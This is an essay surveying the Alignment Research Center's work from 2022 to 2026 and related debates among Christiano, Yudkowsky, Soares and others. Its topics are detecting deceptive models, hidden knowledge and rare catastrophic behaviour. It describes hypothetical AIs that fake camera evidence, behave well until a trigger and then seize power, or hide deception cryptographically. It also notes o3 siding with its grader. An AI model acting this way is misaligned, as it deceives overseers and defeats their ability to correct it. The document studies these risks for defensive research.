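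*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how a trait can spread even though nobody rewards it. The experiment used a very simple model that stores the probability of each possible action. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but good actions were more likely to have the trait. As training made good actions more frequent, the trait became more frequent too. It declined when bad actions were the ones more likely to have it.

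The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, closely predicted these changes. In the equation's simplest form, a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with reward. For a trait that appears in a fraction p of actions and comes with an extra reward d, the covariance is p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, the covariance is 0.009 for a trait that appears in 10% of actions and about 0.0001 for one that appears in 0.1%. If no action has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. This supports Turner's emphasis on what the model is like when reinforcement learning begins. However, a neural network could still acquire a trait indirectly, because an update to one behaviour can change others.

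A low starting probability may not be enough protection. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reasoning about reward, which helps in every environment, with skills that earn high reward without any thought of it. Reward-seeking can start out rarer and still come to dominate if training is diverse enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by about the same factor. If that factor were 3, reward-seeking could start out a thousand times rarer and still dominate with 27 times as much diversity. A builder who relies on Turner's argument would therefore have to show that the starting model thinks about its reward rarely enough for the variety of tasks on which developers plan to train it.

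## What the Alignment Research Center did next, 2022 to 2026

In the ELK report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance that the next year would bring enough progress to change the whole picture of the problem. He and his colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be significantly closer to a solution, or at least to understanding why the problem is hard.

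ARC still has no worst-case solution, but its approach has changed. By late 2022 it had switched from looking for a penalty that favours honest reporters to trying to explain why a model produces a particular output. A generous judge might count this as the major progress that Christiano thought 25% likely, but it replaced one unsolved problem with several others. ARC has since changed direction more than once, usually because the previous plan depended on something nobody could define or find.

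### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) applies the ELK report's idea of asking why a reporter's answers are consistent directly to the predictor. Developers collect pictures in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe, and find an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings lead it to predict them. When the predictor later predicts another picture in which the diamond looks safe, they check whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, they treat the prediction as suspicious.

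Suppose the usual explanation for why the picture stays the same from one frame to the next is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture still doesn't change, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even a copy that is correct down to the last atom would not fit the usual explanation, because that arrangement lasts by withstanding small disturbances, and the swap was a huge disturbance that happened to leave every atom in the right place.

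Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they appear normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether it shows a safe diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f in training. For a new input x*, the developers want to know how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary in training.

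An algorithm checks the explanation, so no human has to read it and it can use whatever concepts the predictor uses. Nobody has to translate alien concepts into human ones. ARC also hoped this approach would catch deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. When such an AI turned on its developers, its answers would have different causes from before.

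ARC suggested testing anomaly detection in the Game of Life, on a 100-by-100 grid with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 200 steps to get from one sensor to the other. In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has set off both. Later, two gliders might produce the same readings by coincidence. The sensors can't distinguish the two cases, but a detector that examines how the model predicted the readings might. ARC expected ordinary training to solve such toy problems anyway, because nothing in them makes a human simulator easier to learn. It wanted a solution based on anomaly detection because that might carry over to harder cases.

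A breaker can attack this strategy with a false alarm. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, gave an example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond never leaves the vault. No nanobots appeared in training. It's unclear whether the diamond is still there "for the usual reason", and Matolcsi doubted that any definition of that phrase would flag tampered cameras without also flagging this legitimate defence.

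ARC's proposed answer relied on the fact that half-finished tampering can leave inconsistencies. If the AI plans to fake the pictures from two cameras, deleting half of its actions may leave one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest plan may let the robber take the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Developers could therefore use the predictor to check what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its actions, and reject the plan if the cameras ever disagreed.

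Matolcsi liked the idea but saw several problems with it. A plan with 50 actions has more than 10¹⁵ subsets, although he thought an efficient search could probably handle that. An AI might also hire people to tamper with every camera, so that removing some of its actions would never leave the job half done. In the clearest counterexample, a robber tries to tamper with both cameras while the AI defends them. If half of the AI's actions are missing, it defends only one camera, the pictures differ, and the test rejects an honest plan. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

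*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's plan, mostly "on the back burner". Nobody had turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the post's author couldn't explain how it would work.

### Heuristic arguments

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires a definition of "explanation". Requiring a mathematical proof would be too demanding, since nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that the diamonds it predicts will stay where they are. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) therefore looks at the heuristic arguments that mathematicians use when they can't prove something. In many of these arguments, they treat two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

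Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, are a standard example. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², which adds up to roughly 6,250 pairs below one million. But they aren't independent, since n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Correcting for divisibility by 2 and by every other prime raises the estimate to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169. This argument gives good reason to believe that there are infinitely many twin primes, but it doesn't prove it.

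ARC wanted an algorithm that could do the same for any computation, revising its estimate each time somebody supplied a new argument. ARC used circuits as a simplified setting. Suppose z₁, z₂ and z₃ are each true half the time, and a circuit outputs "true" if both (z₁ AND z₂) and (z₂ AND z₃) are true. Each of the two parts is true a quarter of the time, so the presumption of independence gives 1/16. If somebody then points out that both parts use z₂, the estimate rises to the correct value, 1/8.

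Some estimates should be hard to change much. SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns any data into 256 bits. The presumption of independence gives a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶ that all 256 bits are zero. Arguments that adjust this by a similarly tiny amount are easy to find, but one that raised it to 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in cryptography.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the remaining work into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular output fits one. ARC expected significant progress on defining and checking within six months. It had no simple argument that finding explanations was feasible, and considered this the main technical risk. According to Matolcsi, ARC later stopped trying to formalise every kind of heuristic argument in mathematics and concentrated on those most relevant to neural networks.

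### The no-coincidence conjecture

There may not always be an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle", roughly that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. ARC's plan depends on something similar being true of neural networks, because a trained network does far better on its task than a random one.

The principle is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC looked for a precise version. It first tried counting triangles in random graphs, but there the principle was true for an uninteresting reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) uses reversible circuits instead. A reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs, so it rearranges the possible strings of bits. Let C be such a circuit acting on strings of 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n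 zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For a random circuit, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. If n is 10, the circuit acts on 30 bits, and 1,048,576 of its possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit rearranges strings at random, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. When P(C) does hold, there may be a simple reason. For example, the circuit might always flip the last bit, so that an input ending in 0 always produces an output ending in 1.

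The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). It receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The second condition rules out a verifier that accepts everything. It also lets the advice be weaker than a proof, because V may wrongly accept a small share of random circuits. A verifier that never made such mistakes would be much less plausible, because claiming that one exists would be close to claiming that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject.

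The conjecture gives the breaker a specific claim to refute. Jacob Hilton of ARC said that if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits turned out to have property P, it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture. He also explained that the principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than would be expected by chance. For example, ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur by luck, and those need no explanation.

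Presenting a particular circuit isn't enough to refute the conjecture, because the breaker would also have to prove that the circuit has property P, and that proof might itself be the advice V needs. Eric Neyman, also at ARC, noted that this protects the conjecture only from breakers who present a specific example. Somebody could still refute it by proving that every possible V misses some circuit, without saying which.

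People outside ARC could now take part without judging whether a story about a robber was plausible. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with one further assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. In *refuting NCP*, a sceptic states several precise versions of the principle and tries to refute them, but according to a later edit, some of these attempts "don't count". The sceptic expects the principle to hold for many systems, often for dull reasons, but not for all.

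A proof of the conjecture would show that good advice exists for every circuit with property P, but not that anybody can find it, so ARC's main risk would be unchanged.

### Matching random sampling

ARC also had no standard for how good an estimate based on an explanation had to be. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes random sampling as the benchmark.

Suppose developers have a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and they want to know how often their model produces one. If the true rate is one in a billion and they can test only 10,000 inputs, they will almost certainly see no catastrophes and learn very little. But suppose they know that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. They can estimate each chance separately with a few million samples in total, then multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that rate directly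 would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

The matching sampling principle is roughly the claim that an estimate computed from a model's structure can always be at least as accurate as one from random samples that uses the same amount of computation. Averaging the results of 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability and ε is 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs and the typical error is 0.005. In ARC's first version of the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting θ of the model's parameters has an explanation π not much longer than θ. Given π, the estimator must be "mechanistic" and at least as accurate as sampling, while taking about as long.

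ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, it means the estimator works from the model's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose an estimator starts with a simple argument that a model's average output is 0, then tests 100 of the model's 2²⁰ inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it at 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless π gave a reason to expect 1 elsewhere. This matters for safety because a deceptive AI might behave well on every tested input.

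ARC itself pointed out an obvious flaw in the first version. The explanation π could contain the right answer, and the estimator could copy it. ARC fixed this by splitting the model's input into a context c and the rest, x, and asking for the model's average output over x in a randomly chosen context. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, so a short π can't list all the answers and has to contain useful information about the model itself.

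Another version requires an algorithm that finds the explanation, π, by tracking the model's training and building π at the same time, with a similar amount of compute. If building π took as much compute as training the model, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

### Estimates for random networks

The Alignment Research Center soon used the principle to develop algorithms it could test against sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has.

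The most important result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to every number, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a number z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

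ARC's method, cumulant propagation, does this kind of calculation for a whole network. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and estimates the means, variances and correlations of the numbers in each layer in turn, without running the network on any actual input. The more of these statistics (called cumulants) it tracks, the more accurate the final estimate is.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the method with sampling on networks with random weights. To reach an error of ε in a network with n numbers per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so for any fixed number of layers it is faster than sampling if the layers are wide enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 numbers each, it sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than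 a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much computation as N samples would take, it also sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events to within 30%, even when they were a hundred times smaller than 1/N.

These gains are in the number of arithmetic operations. Sampling often took less time to run, because ARC hadn't tried hard to make its programs efficient. The method also works less well on deep networks. In 2026 ARC and the company AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve on it, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The first phase used networks of the same width as ARC's tests but with 32 layers, and one entrant who used a method similar to ARC's conceded that sampling had won on the raw score. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes a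 second phase, which closed in October 2026, with wider, shallower networks.

The most serious limitation is that the weights must be random. Training creates structure, and small correlations that the algorithm can safely ignore in a random network may determine what a trained one does. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. It still needs a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. By 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving the kind of structure training creates, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

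### Networks as counterexamples

In ARC's newer work, the breaker's counterexample can be a program rather than a world like those described in the ELK report. One example comes from cryptography, where most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does on the inputs they try. If training produced a network scrambled in this way, even a perfect method for analysing finished networks would find nothing more than that.

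ARC's response is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. The scrambled network is a good candidate for a hard problem because every method that uses only the finished weights fails on it.

Another counterexample defeats ARC's hope of explaining a trained network by finding a compressed description of its weights. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, to its own weights. The useful structure might then be in the function's output rather than in the weights, so the compression would miss it. ARC reported this problem in the same post that suggested the idea.

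These counterexamples are easier to check than a story about alien concepts, and they show more clearly which assumption fails. But the breaker's job still involves judging whether an estimator counts as mechanistic. ARC also gained precision partly by working on a problem that is easier to state but very different from the original one. An estimate of a random network's average output doesn't show whether anyone has stolen a diamond.

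### Matolcsi's criticism

Matolcsi was very sceptical that ARC's plan would work when he left. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he concentrates on what he calls empirical regularities. If someone types "Barack", the language model GPT-2 will continue with "Obama". The full reason includes an election and the history behind it, none of which is inside the network. Anyone explaining the network therefore has to take some facts as given. But if they can also take "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, their explanation will not reveal a deceptive model. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts could be left unexplained.

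The search for explanations could also waste computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't connect the two. An algorithm that prefers deeper explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use, before it got to the parts of the model that could hide deception.

In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi raises a similar problem for estimates of rare disasters. Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high. The correlation depends on the people who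 write the prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the network might not reveal it.

Matolcsi also repeats an old counterexample of Christiano's. An AI plans to behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, and then to seize power. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that nobody has been able to factor. Any test inputs that people can construct in advance are extremely unlikely to contain its factors, so the estimated risk will be too small for training to correct. But somebody will eventually factor the number. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted that it would need more sophisticated methods to handle this case.

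The practical results available in 2025 were also discouraging. Methods based on the presumption of independence did worse than importance sampling, which tries more of the inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for the oversampling. A later talk, *Low probability estimation*, notes that methods that look inside the model did beat plain sampling.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported Matolcsi while he wrote his criticisms and recommended them to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. One ARC researcher first replied that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would be useful even if the larger plan failed, and that empirical regularities could be dealt with later. After further discussion, the researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid these regularities, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

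In 2026 ARC set a bolder goal: to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and treat only facts about the outside world as given. It no longer accepts unexplained facts about a computation, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. ARC would prefer the facts it takes as given to be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a network, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

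Under the new plan, developers would also build one explanation of the whole model, about as large as the model itself, instead of choosing which behaviours to explain. They would leave unimportant details to the estimator, which can examine them when someone asks a specific question. ARC admitted that this makes the early stages more ambitious, but argued that failure would at least be easier to recognise. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it.

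His experience is also evidence about whether people can learn ARC's way of thinking. He seems to have learned to find flaws in the proposals without understanding why their builders believed in them. He spent more than a year at ARC and volunteered to explain the plan publicly, but put this off because he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He wrote that he never fully understood their thinking. Still, he produced clear counterexamples to parts of the plan, and one of his objections changed a colleague's mind.

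Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can do the work better than its researchers at about 10%. His 50% estimate from 2021 was the chance that a solution to ELK is possible at all, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean he has become more pessimistic. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

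### Hidden knowledge in trained models

While ARC worked on theory, other researchers tried to get language models to reveal what they know. Language models are a concrete case of the problem because they are first trained to predict text that people have written. The open research group EleutherAI notes that people often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text isn't always true. Every such model therefore starts out as a human simulator in a weak sense.

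An early method came from Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They gave a model both a statement and its negation, and trained a probe, a small function that reads the model's internal activity, to assign a probability to each. If these probabilities are p and q, the probe minimises

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probability of 50% for everything. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the loss is 0.01, but if both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The method needs no human labels, so it can't pick up labellers' mistakes. But a breaker from the ELK report would object that people's beliefs usually satisfy both conditions too, so a probe could find what a person would believe instead of what the model knows.

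EleutherAI built on this work in 2023 by training "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could often recover the correct answer from a model's internal activity even when its written answer was wrong. This showed that a model can retain knowledge that it doesn't report. But the researchers had created the gap between knowledge and output themselves, and they knew the right answers.

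*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests whether detectors can flag cases in which a quirky model's internal activity differs from its activity on trusted examples. The researchers tried many ways of measuring the difference. Some detectors were very accurate on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them. The detectors used practical statistical tests rather than the full explanations ARC hopes for, so the result doesn't refute ARC's idea.

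In February 2026, Anthropic published a stress test of methods that use no labels and methods that train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will also answer hard ones correctly. The ELK report started with the second approach as its baseline and found a theoretical counterexample to it. Anthropic's test used new datasets designed to include difficulties that these methods would probably face in practice.

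None of these experiments shows a model that has learned, without anyone intending it, to report what people would believe about events they can't check. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because researchers can confirm that a report is false only if they know the truth some other way. The closest evidence is that o3 became more inclined to side with its grader during training. That supports the more general worry that a model may learn to satisfy whoever judges it, but doesn't show that o3 was hiding knowledge its grader lacked.

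## The pessimists' objection and Christiano's reply

ARC's players found most of their difficulties on paper, before anyone could look for them in a trained model. Yudkowsky agrees that people have to find the dangers in advance, but he is pessimistic because he thinks few people can.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't understand how his own ability to see such dangers unprompted works. He guesses that it has something to do with security mindset (roughly, treating a system as unsafe until there is a good argument that it isn't), refusing to play out scripts, and being able to work in a field that is in chaos.

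He argues that reading the list and agreeing with it does not make someone a core alignment researcher, because a peer would be able to write it from scratch without prompting. He is sure that some of his analysis is mistaken, but he thinks that finding the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. Nobody else had written it during the roughly five years he was busy with other things. He allows that someone may have known it all but been unable to write clearly, though he isn't hopeful about that. He concludes that humanity has "only one gamepiece that can do that", meaning only one person who can write such a list.

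The list ends by describing worlds that survive. They have had a written plan for decades. Their leading researchers look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to others. When someone there raises a possible lethal problem, others respond with a way of dealing with it or a reason why it won't happen. In our world, he says, people shrug and want to wait for experimental evidence.

Foresight matters so much to him because developers can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He also expects many problems to stay hidden while AI is too weak to be dangerous. If AI deceiving its programmers appears about as early as the typical problem, about half of the others will appear later. Developers could try to produce these problems early, in a laboratory, but only if somebody has foreseen them, and they would need to foresee all the lethal ones.

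Suppose there are 20 lethal problems, and a skilled breaker has a 90% chance of noticing each one, independently. The breaker has only about a 12% chance of noticing all 20. Adding a second breaker who is equally good but has different blind spots raises that chance to about 82%. So even on Yudkowsky's assumptions, a second person with the ability would be very valuable, and so would a method that could produce one.

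Some readers doubted Yudkowsky's account of the ability. One thought it was inconsistent with his autobiographical essays, which describe how he got the problem wrong before he got it right. Another pointed out that many twentieth-century physicists could not have worked out the foundations of quantum mechanics or general relativity, but did useful work once they had them. Yudkowsky's test would have excluded those physicists. The second objection is a good one about research in general, but it is weaker for a field that still lacks its foundations.

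### Ten difficulties

Christiano answered the list later that month. He said the ELK report contains at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the list's technical ones. About half overlap with the list, and he thought the other half were if anything more important, because they bear on realistic alignment strategies.

Yudkowsky's technical points are numbered 10 to 36. The table pairs eleven difficulties from the ELK report with the closest of these points. The pairings are judgement calls, and Christiano might have chosen a different ten.

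| Difficulty in the ELK report | Nearest point in *AGI Ruin* | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can fake what the cameras show, however many there are | 19: no webcam picture guarantees that the world outside is safe | Close |
| A reporter that imitates people fits correct labels as well as an honest one | 21: nothing corrects a goal that fits the test cases and goes wrong elsewhere | Close |
| If people mislabel a clip, the imitator fits better | 20: the best predictor of human answers also predicts human errors | Close |
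| People can't label tricks that depend on facts they don't know | 30: people can't check a plan that uses knowledge they lack | Close |
| The AI's concepts may not line up with human ones | 33: the AI's thoughts are utterly alien | Close |
| Teaching people what the AI knows may cost far more than training the AI | 30, which doesn't mention cost | Partial |
| As the predictor grows, honesty may need a more complex reporter than imitation does | 12: problems absent in weak systems may appear in strong ones | Partial |
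| A dishonest reporter may learn to pass consistency checks | 27: training against a detector also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect | Partial |
| Imitation may be fast enough on any question in the training data | None | None |
| What people will believe may be easier to predict than the truth | None | None |
| A penalty for working with many predictors fails if the predictor has a short description | None | None |

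Counted generously, then, Christiano was right on both numbers. There are eleven difficulties, and Yudkowsky makes nearly the same point about five of them.

A stricter judge would merge the two rows about labels, since both describe a reporter that imitates people. They would also remove the rows on speed and consistency checks, which Christiano and colleagues admitted they hadn't established, and the row on short descriptions, which concerns a flaw in one particular penalty. That would leave seven rows, four of which are on Yudkowsky's list. "At least ten" is therefore a little high if every difficulty has to be as solid and general as the ones Yudkowsky names.

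The comparison looks worse for ARC in the other direction, since the table uses only seven of Yudkowsky's 27 technical points. A few of the remaining twenty are closely related to those seven, but most are about something else. For example, he argues that training an AI on a goal doesn't make it pursue that goal (16), that a sudden gain in ability could break many safeguards at once (15), and that an AI has reason to resist shutdown because it can't achieve anything when it is off (23). The ELK report omits these points because it deliberately took on a smaller problem, but the omissions mean that it can't substitute for the list.

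The five close matches are weak evidence that people other than Yudkowsky find such problems unprompted, because Christiano had spent years in contact with Yudkowsky's institute. The difficulties without a close match are better evidence. The story of the careful robber, for instance, came out of an attempt to break one specific penalty, and it exposed a problem that isn't on Yudkowsky's list. This suggests that Yudkowsky isn't the only person who can find such problems. But the people who published the story included one of the field's most experienced theorists, so it can't show that the method would work as well for a beginner.

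Yudkowsky could object that a breaker is prompted by the proposal under attack. But a researcher who plays both roles also writes the proposal. A routine that gets people to prompt themselves would do part of what Yudkowsky's mysterious ability does for him, and people could at least write the routine down.

Others could also extend the list quickly. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that much of it was already in print, then named off the top of his head five important concerns he thought it left out. One was that a deceptive model might hide its deception cryptographically, so that nobody could verify its safety without access to its training. ARC later ran into almost the same case when it considered scrambled networks. Another was that a model trained to favour some kind of algorithm might run a search of its own that doesn't share that preference.

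Yudkowsky encouraged him to turn these into a long post, but said he himself had been trying to list more central difficulties. One of Yudkowsky's defenders added that even Hubinger's best-known work, on trained models that develop their own goals, built on an idea of Yudkowsky's.

The trouble with this response is that somebody has to decide which difficulties are central. If Yudkowsky decides, a newcomer can find a real problem and still fail his test. Christiano thought the list's emphasis mostly reflected its author's interests. Neither proposed a way for a third party to decide which difficulties are central.

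### A bridge that stands

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already argued about how hard the problem is in the comments on *My research methodology*. Christiano had originally written that egregious misalignment felt like an extreme and somewhat strange failure that should be avoidable whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. Yudkowsky found this a bizarre way to describe what they both considered the default result of optimising for almost anything. He worried that a newcomer might conclude that an AI becomes deceptive only if somebody adds unusual code. He thought developers would need to add something to prevent deception, and that nobody could yet describe it in enough detail for an ordinary machine-learning engineer to start programming it.

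Christiano reworded the sentence but stood by the idea. He compared egregious misalignment to unzipping a malicious file that makes a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. Carelessly written software may well allow this, but it is still a strange thing for an unzipping program to do. Programmers should be able to rule it out without first learning everything about compression.

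Another commenter compared AI to bridges. Most physically possible bridges would fall down, but it's a safe bet that a real one won't collapse the moment it is finished. The commenter argued that we can therefore learn little about the designs engineers choose from what happens to a typical possible design. Yudkowsky replied that this relies on somebody being able to "sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall over", and that nobody could do this for AI. Someone else asked whether bridges hadn't fallen down quite often in the thousands of years before engineers had exact models.

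ARC's record since then supports Yudkowsky on this point, since it still has no design that it trusts in the worst case.

Christiano's answer to the earlier comment applies here too. He doesn't accept that the default outcome of optimising for almost anything is also the default outcome when people try to build useful AI. He was much more optimistic than Yudkowsky about inventing new alignment technology, but he thought this reduced the total risk by perhaps 25–50%. More of their disagreement came from his belief that "winging it" would probably work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. He could therefore grant that nobody had sketched a sound bridge and remain fairly hopeful, and repeated wins for the breaker needn't bring his overall estimate of the risk close to Yudkowsky's.

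Bridges are also an awkward comparison for Christiano's research because any bridge will collapse under enough weight. He said that if someone asked for a bridge that stands even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" A correctly written unzipping program, however, can be safe against every malicious file. The worst-case standard makes sense if alignment is more like the program. Christiano's intuition is that it is, and he offers this as a reason to try, without claiming to have shown it.

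### Dangers that nobody can describe yet

In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, argued that ELK and most other plans miss the hard part of the alignment problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities carry over to situations far outside its training but its good behaviour does not.

Soares thought that the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as humanity's technological knowledge built up in culture and not in our genes. Developers might then be unable to correct bad behaviour by training against it, at least in time. He also thought that the AI's concepts could quickly become unreadable to the reporter. He imagined somebody who scans mammals' brains throughout their evolution and largely decodes the visual cortex, but is still unprepared for what human brains went on to do. A reporter that kept up with such a change would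 have to understand an alien mind, and perhaps only an AI that had already gone through the same change could do that.

Christiano treated this as a breaker's opening move. He asked what the AI is computing, why that computation keeps working in new situations, and why the reporter stops working. He said that ARC routinely writes down ways abilities could carry over to new situations. An AI might have a causal model of the world that holds everywhere, reason in longer chains from true premises, or keep learning by trial and error after its release. ARC then asks whether an alignment strategy would carry over as well, and adds any gap to its list of problems. Christiano had also looked at sources of ability other than gradient descent. Some raised real problems, but none seemed to him to ruin the plan.

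He also thought Soares had the wrong picture of a reporter. ARC wants to update the reporter as the model changes, rather than have a separate AI decode a finished, alien mind. The task is to start with a good reporter before one step of gradient descent and find a good one after it. This is a much smaller job, but ARC's reply to contest entrants shows how it could fail. When a predictor gradually adopts a second way of predicting, even a small change in its outputs can require an entirely new translation.

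Christiano found Soares's account too vague to help him see why ELK is hard, though he granted that Soares could reasonably say the same about ARC's hopes of solving it. Rohin Shah, whose approach Soares had also discussed, agreed that his plans didn't do much about a sharp left turn, but he thought one was unlikely and preferred to work on the problems he did expect. Christiano can't give that answer for ELK, because by his own standard a failure only has to be possible. He can only ask whether the story of the failure makes sense.

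Wentworth then objected more generally that Christiano was assuming that turning a vague problem into a faithful concrete one is not the hard part. If it is the hard part, a method that works only on concrete problems fails automatically. Wentworth thought that researchers eventually notice similar obstacles in many different strategies. He thought they should act on that impression before they can state it precisely, and mostly dismiss strategies that do nothing about the obstacles. To him, refusing to do so was like saying we have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large trial has finished. He also thought that searching for describable failures would systematically produce strategies that ignore unknown dangers, which is the opposite of security mindset.

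Christiano replied that a problem can be concrete without being formal. It is concrete enough if people can give several examples of how it makes particular strategies fail and say where in a plan it would appear. Deceptive AI, mismatched concepts and the ways debaters can exploit human judges all meet this standard, but he didn't think the sharp left turn did. Nobody had inferred it from a pattern of failed strategies, because existing strategies fail earlier for simpler reasons.

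Christiano illustrated this with a cryptographer working on a better way to distribute keys, so that an attacker can't sit between two people and impersonate each to the other. A sceptic tells her that she is working on minor details, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He thinks that people with a real security mindset spend most of their time on particular attacks, as she does.

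In earlier comments on *My research methodology*, he proposed testing this confidence by comparing a published security analysis of SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, with the software people use. The test would look for an important weakness that the analysis doesn't cover. If somebody already knew of one, or an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort, that would suggest people can foresee attacks by thinking about particular cases. If only an expert could find one, with a lot of work, that would support the pessimists. He guessed that somebody already knew of one.

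Even a good result for SSH would not answer the hardest version of Wentworth's objection, because that version concerns dangers nobody has described. Christiano conceded that his method would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail, but no one could use it to tell a concrete story of the failure. He said he knew of no such argument and was keen to hear one.

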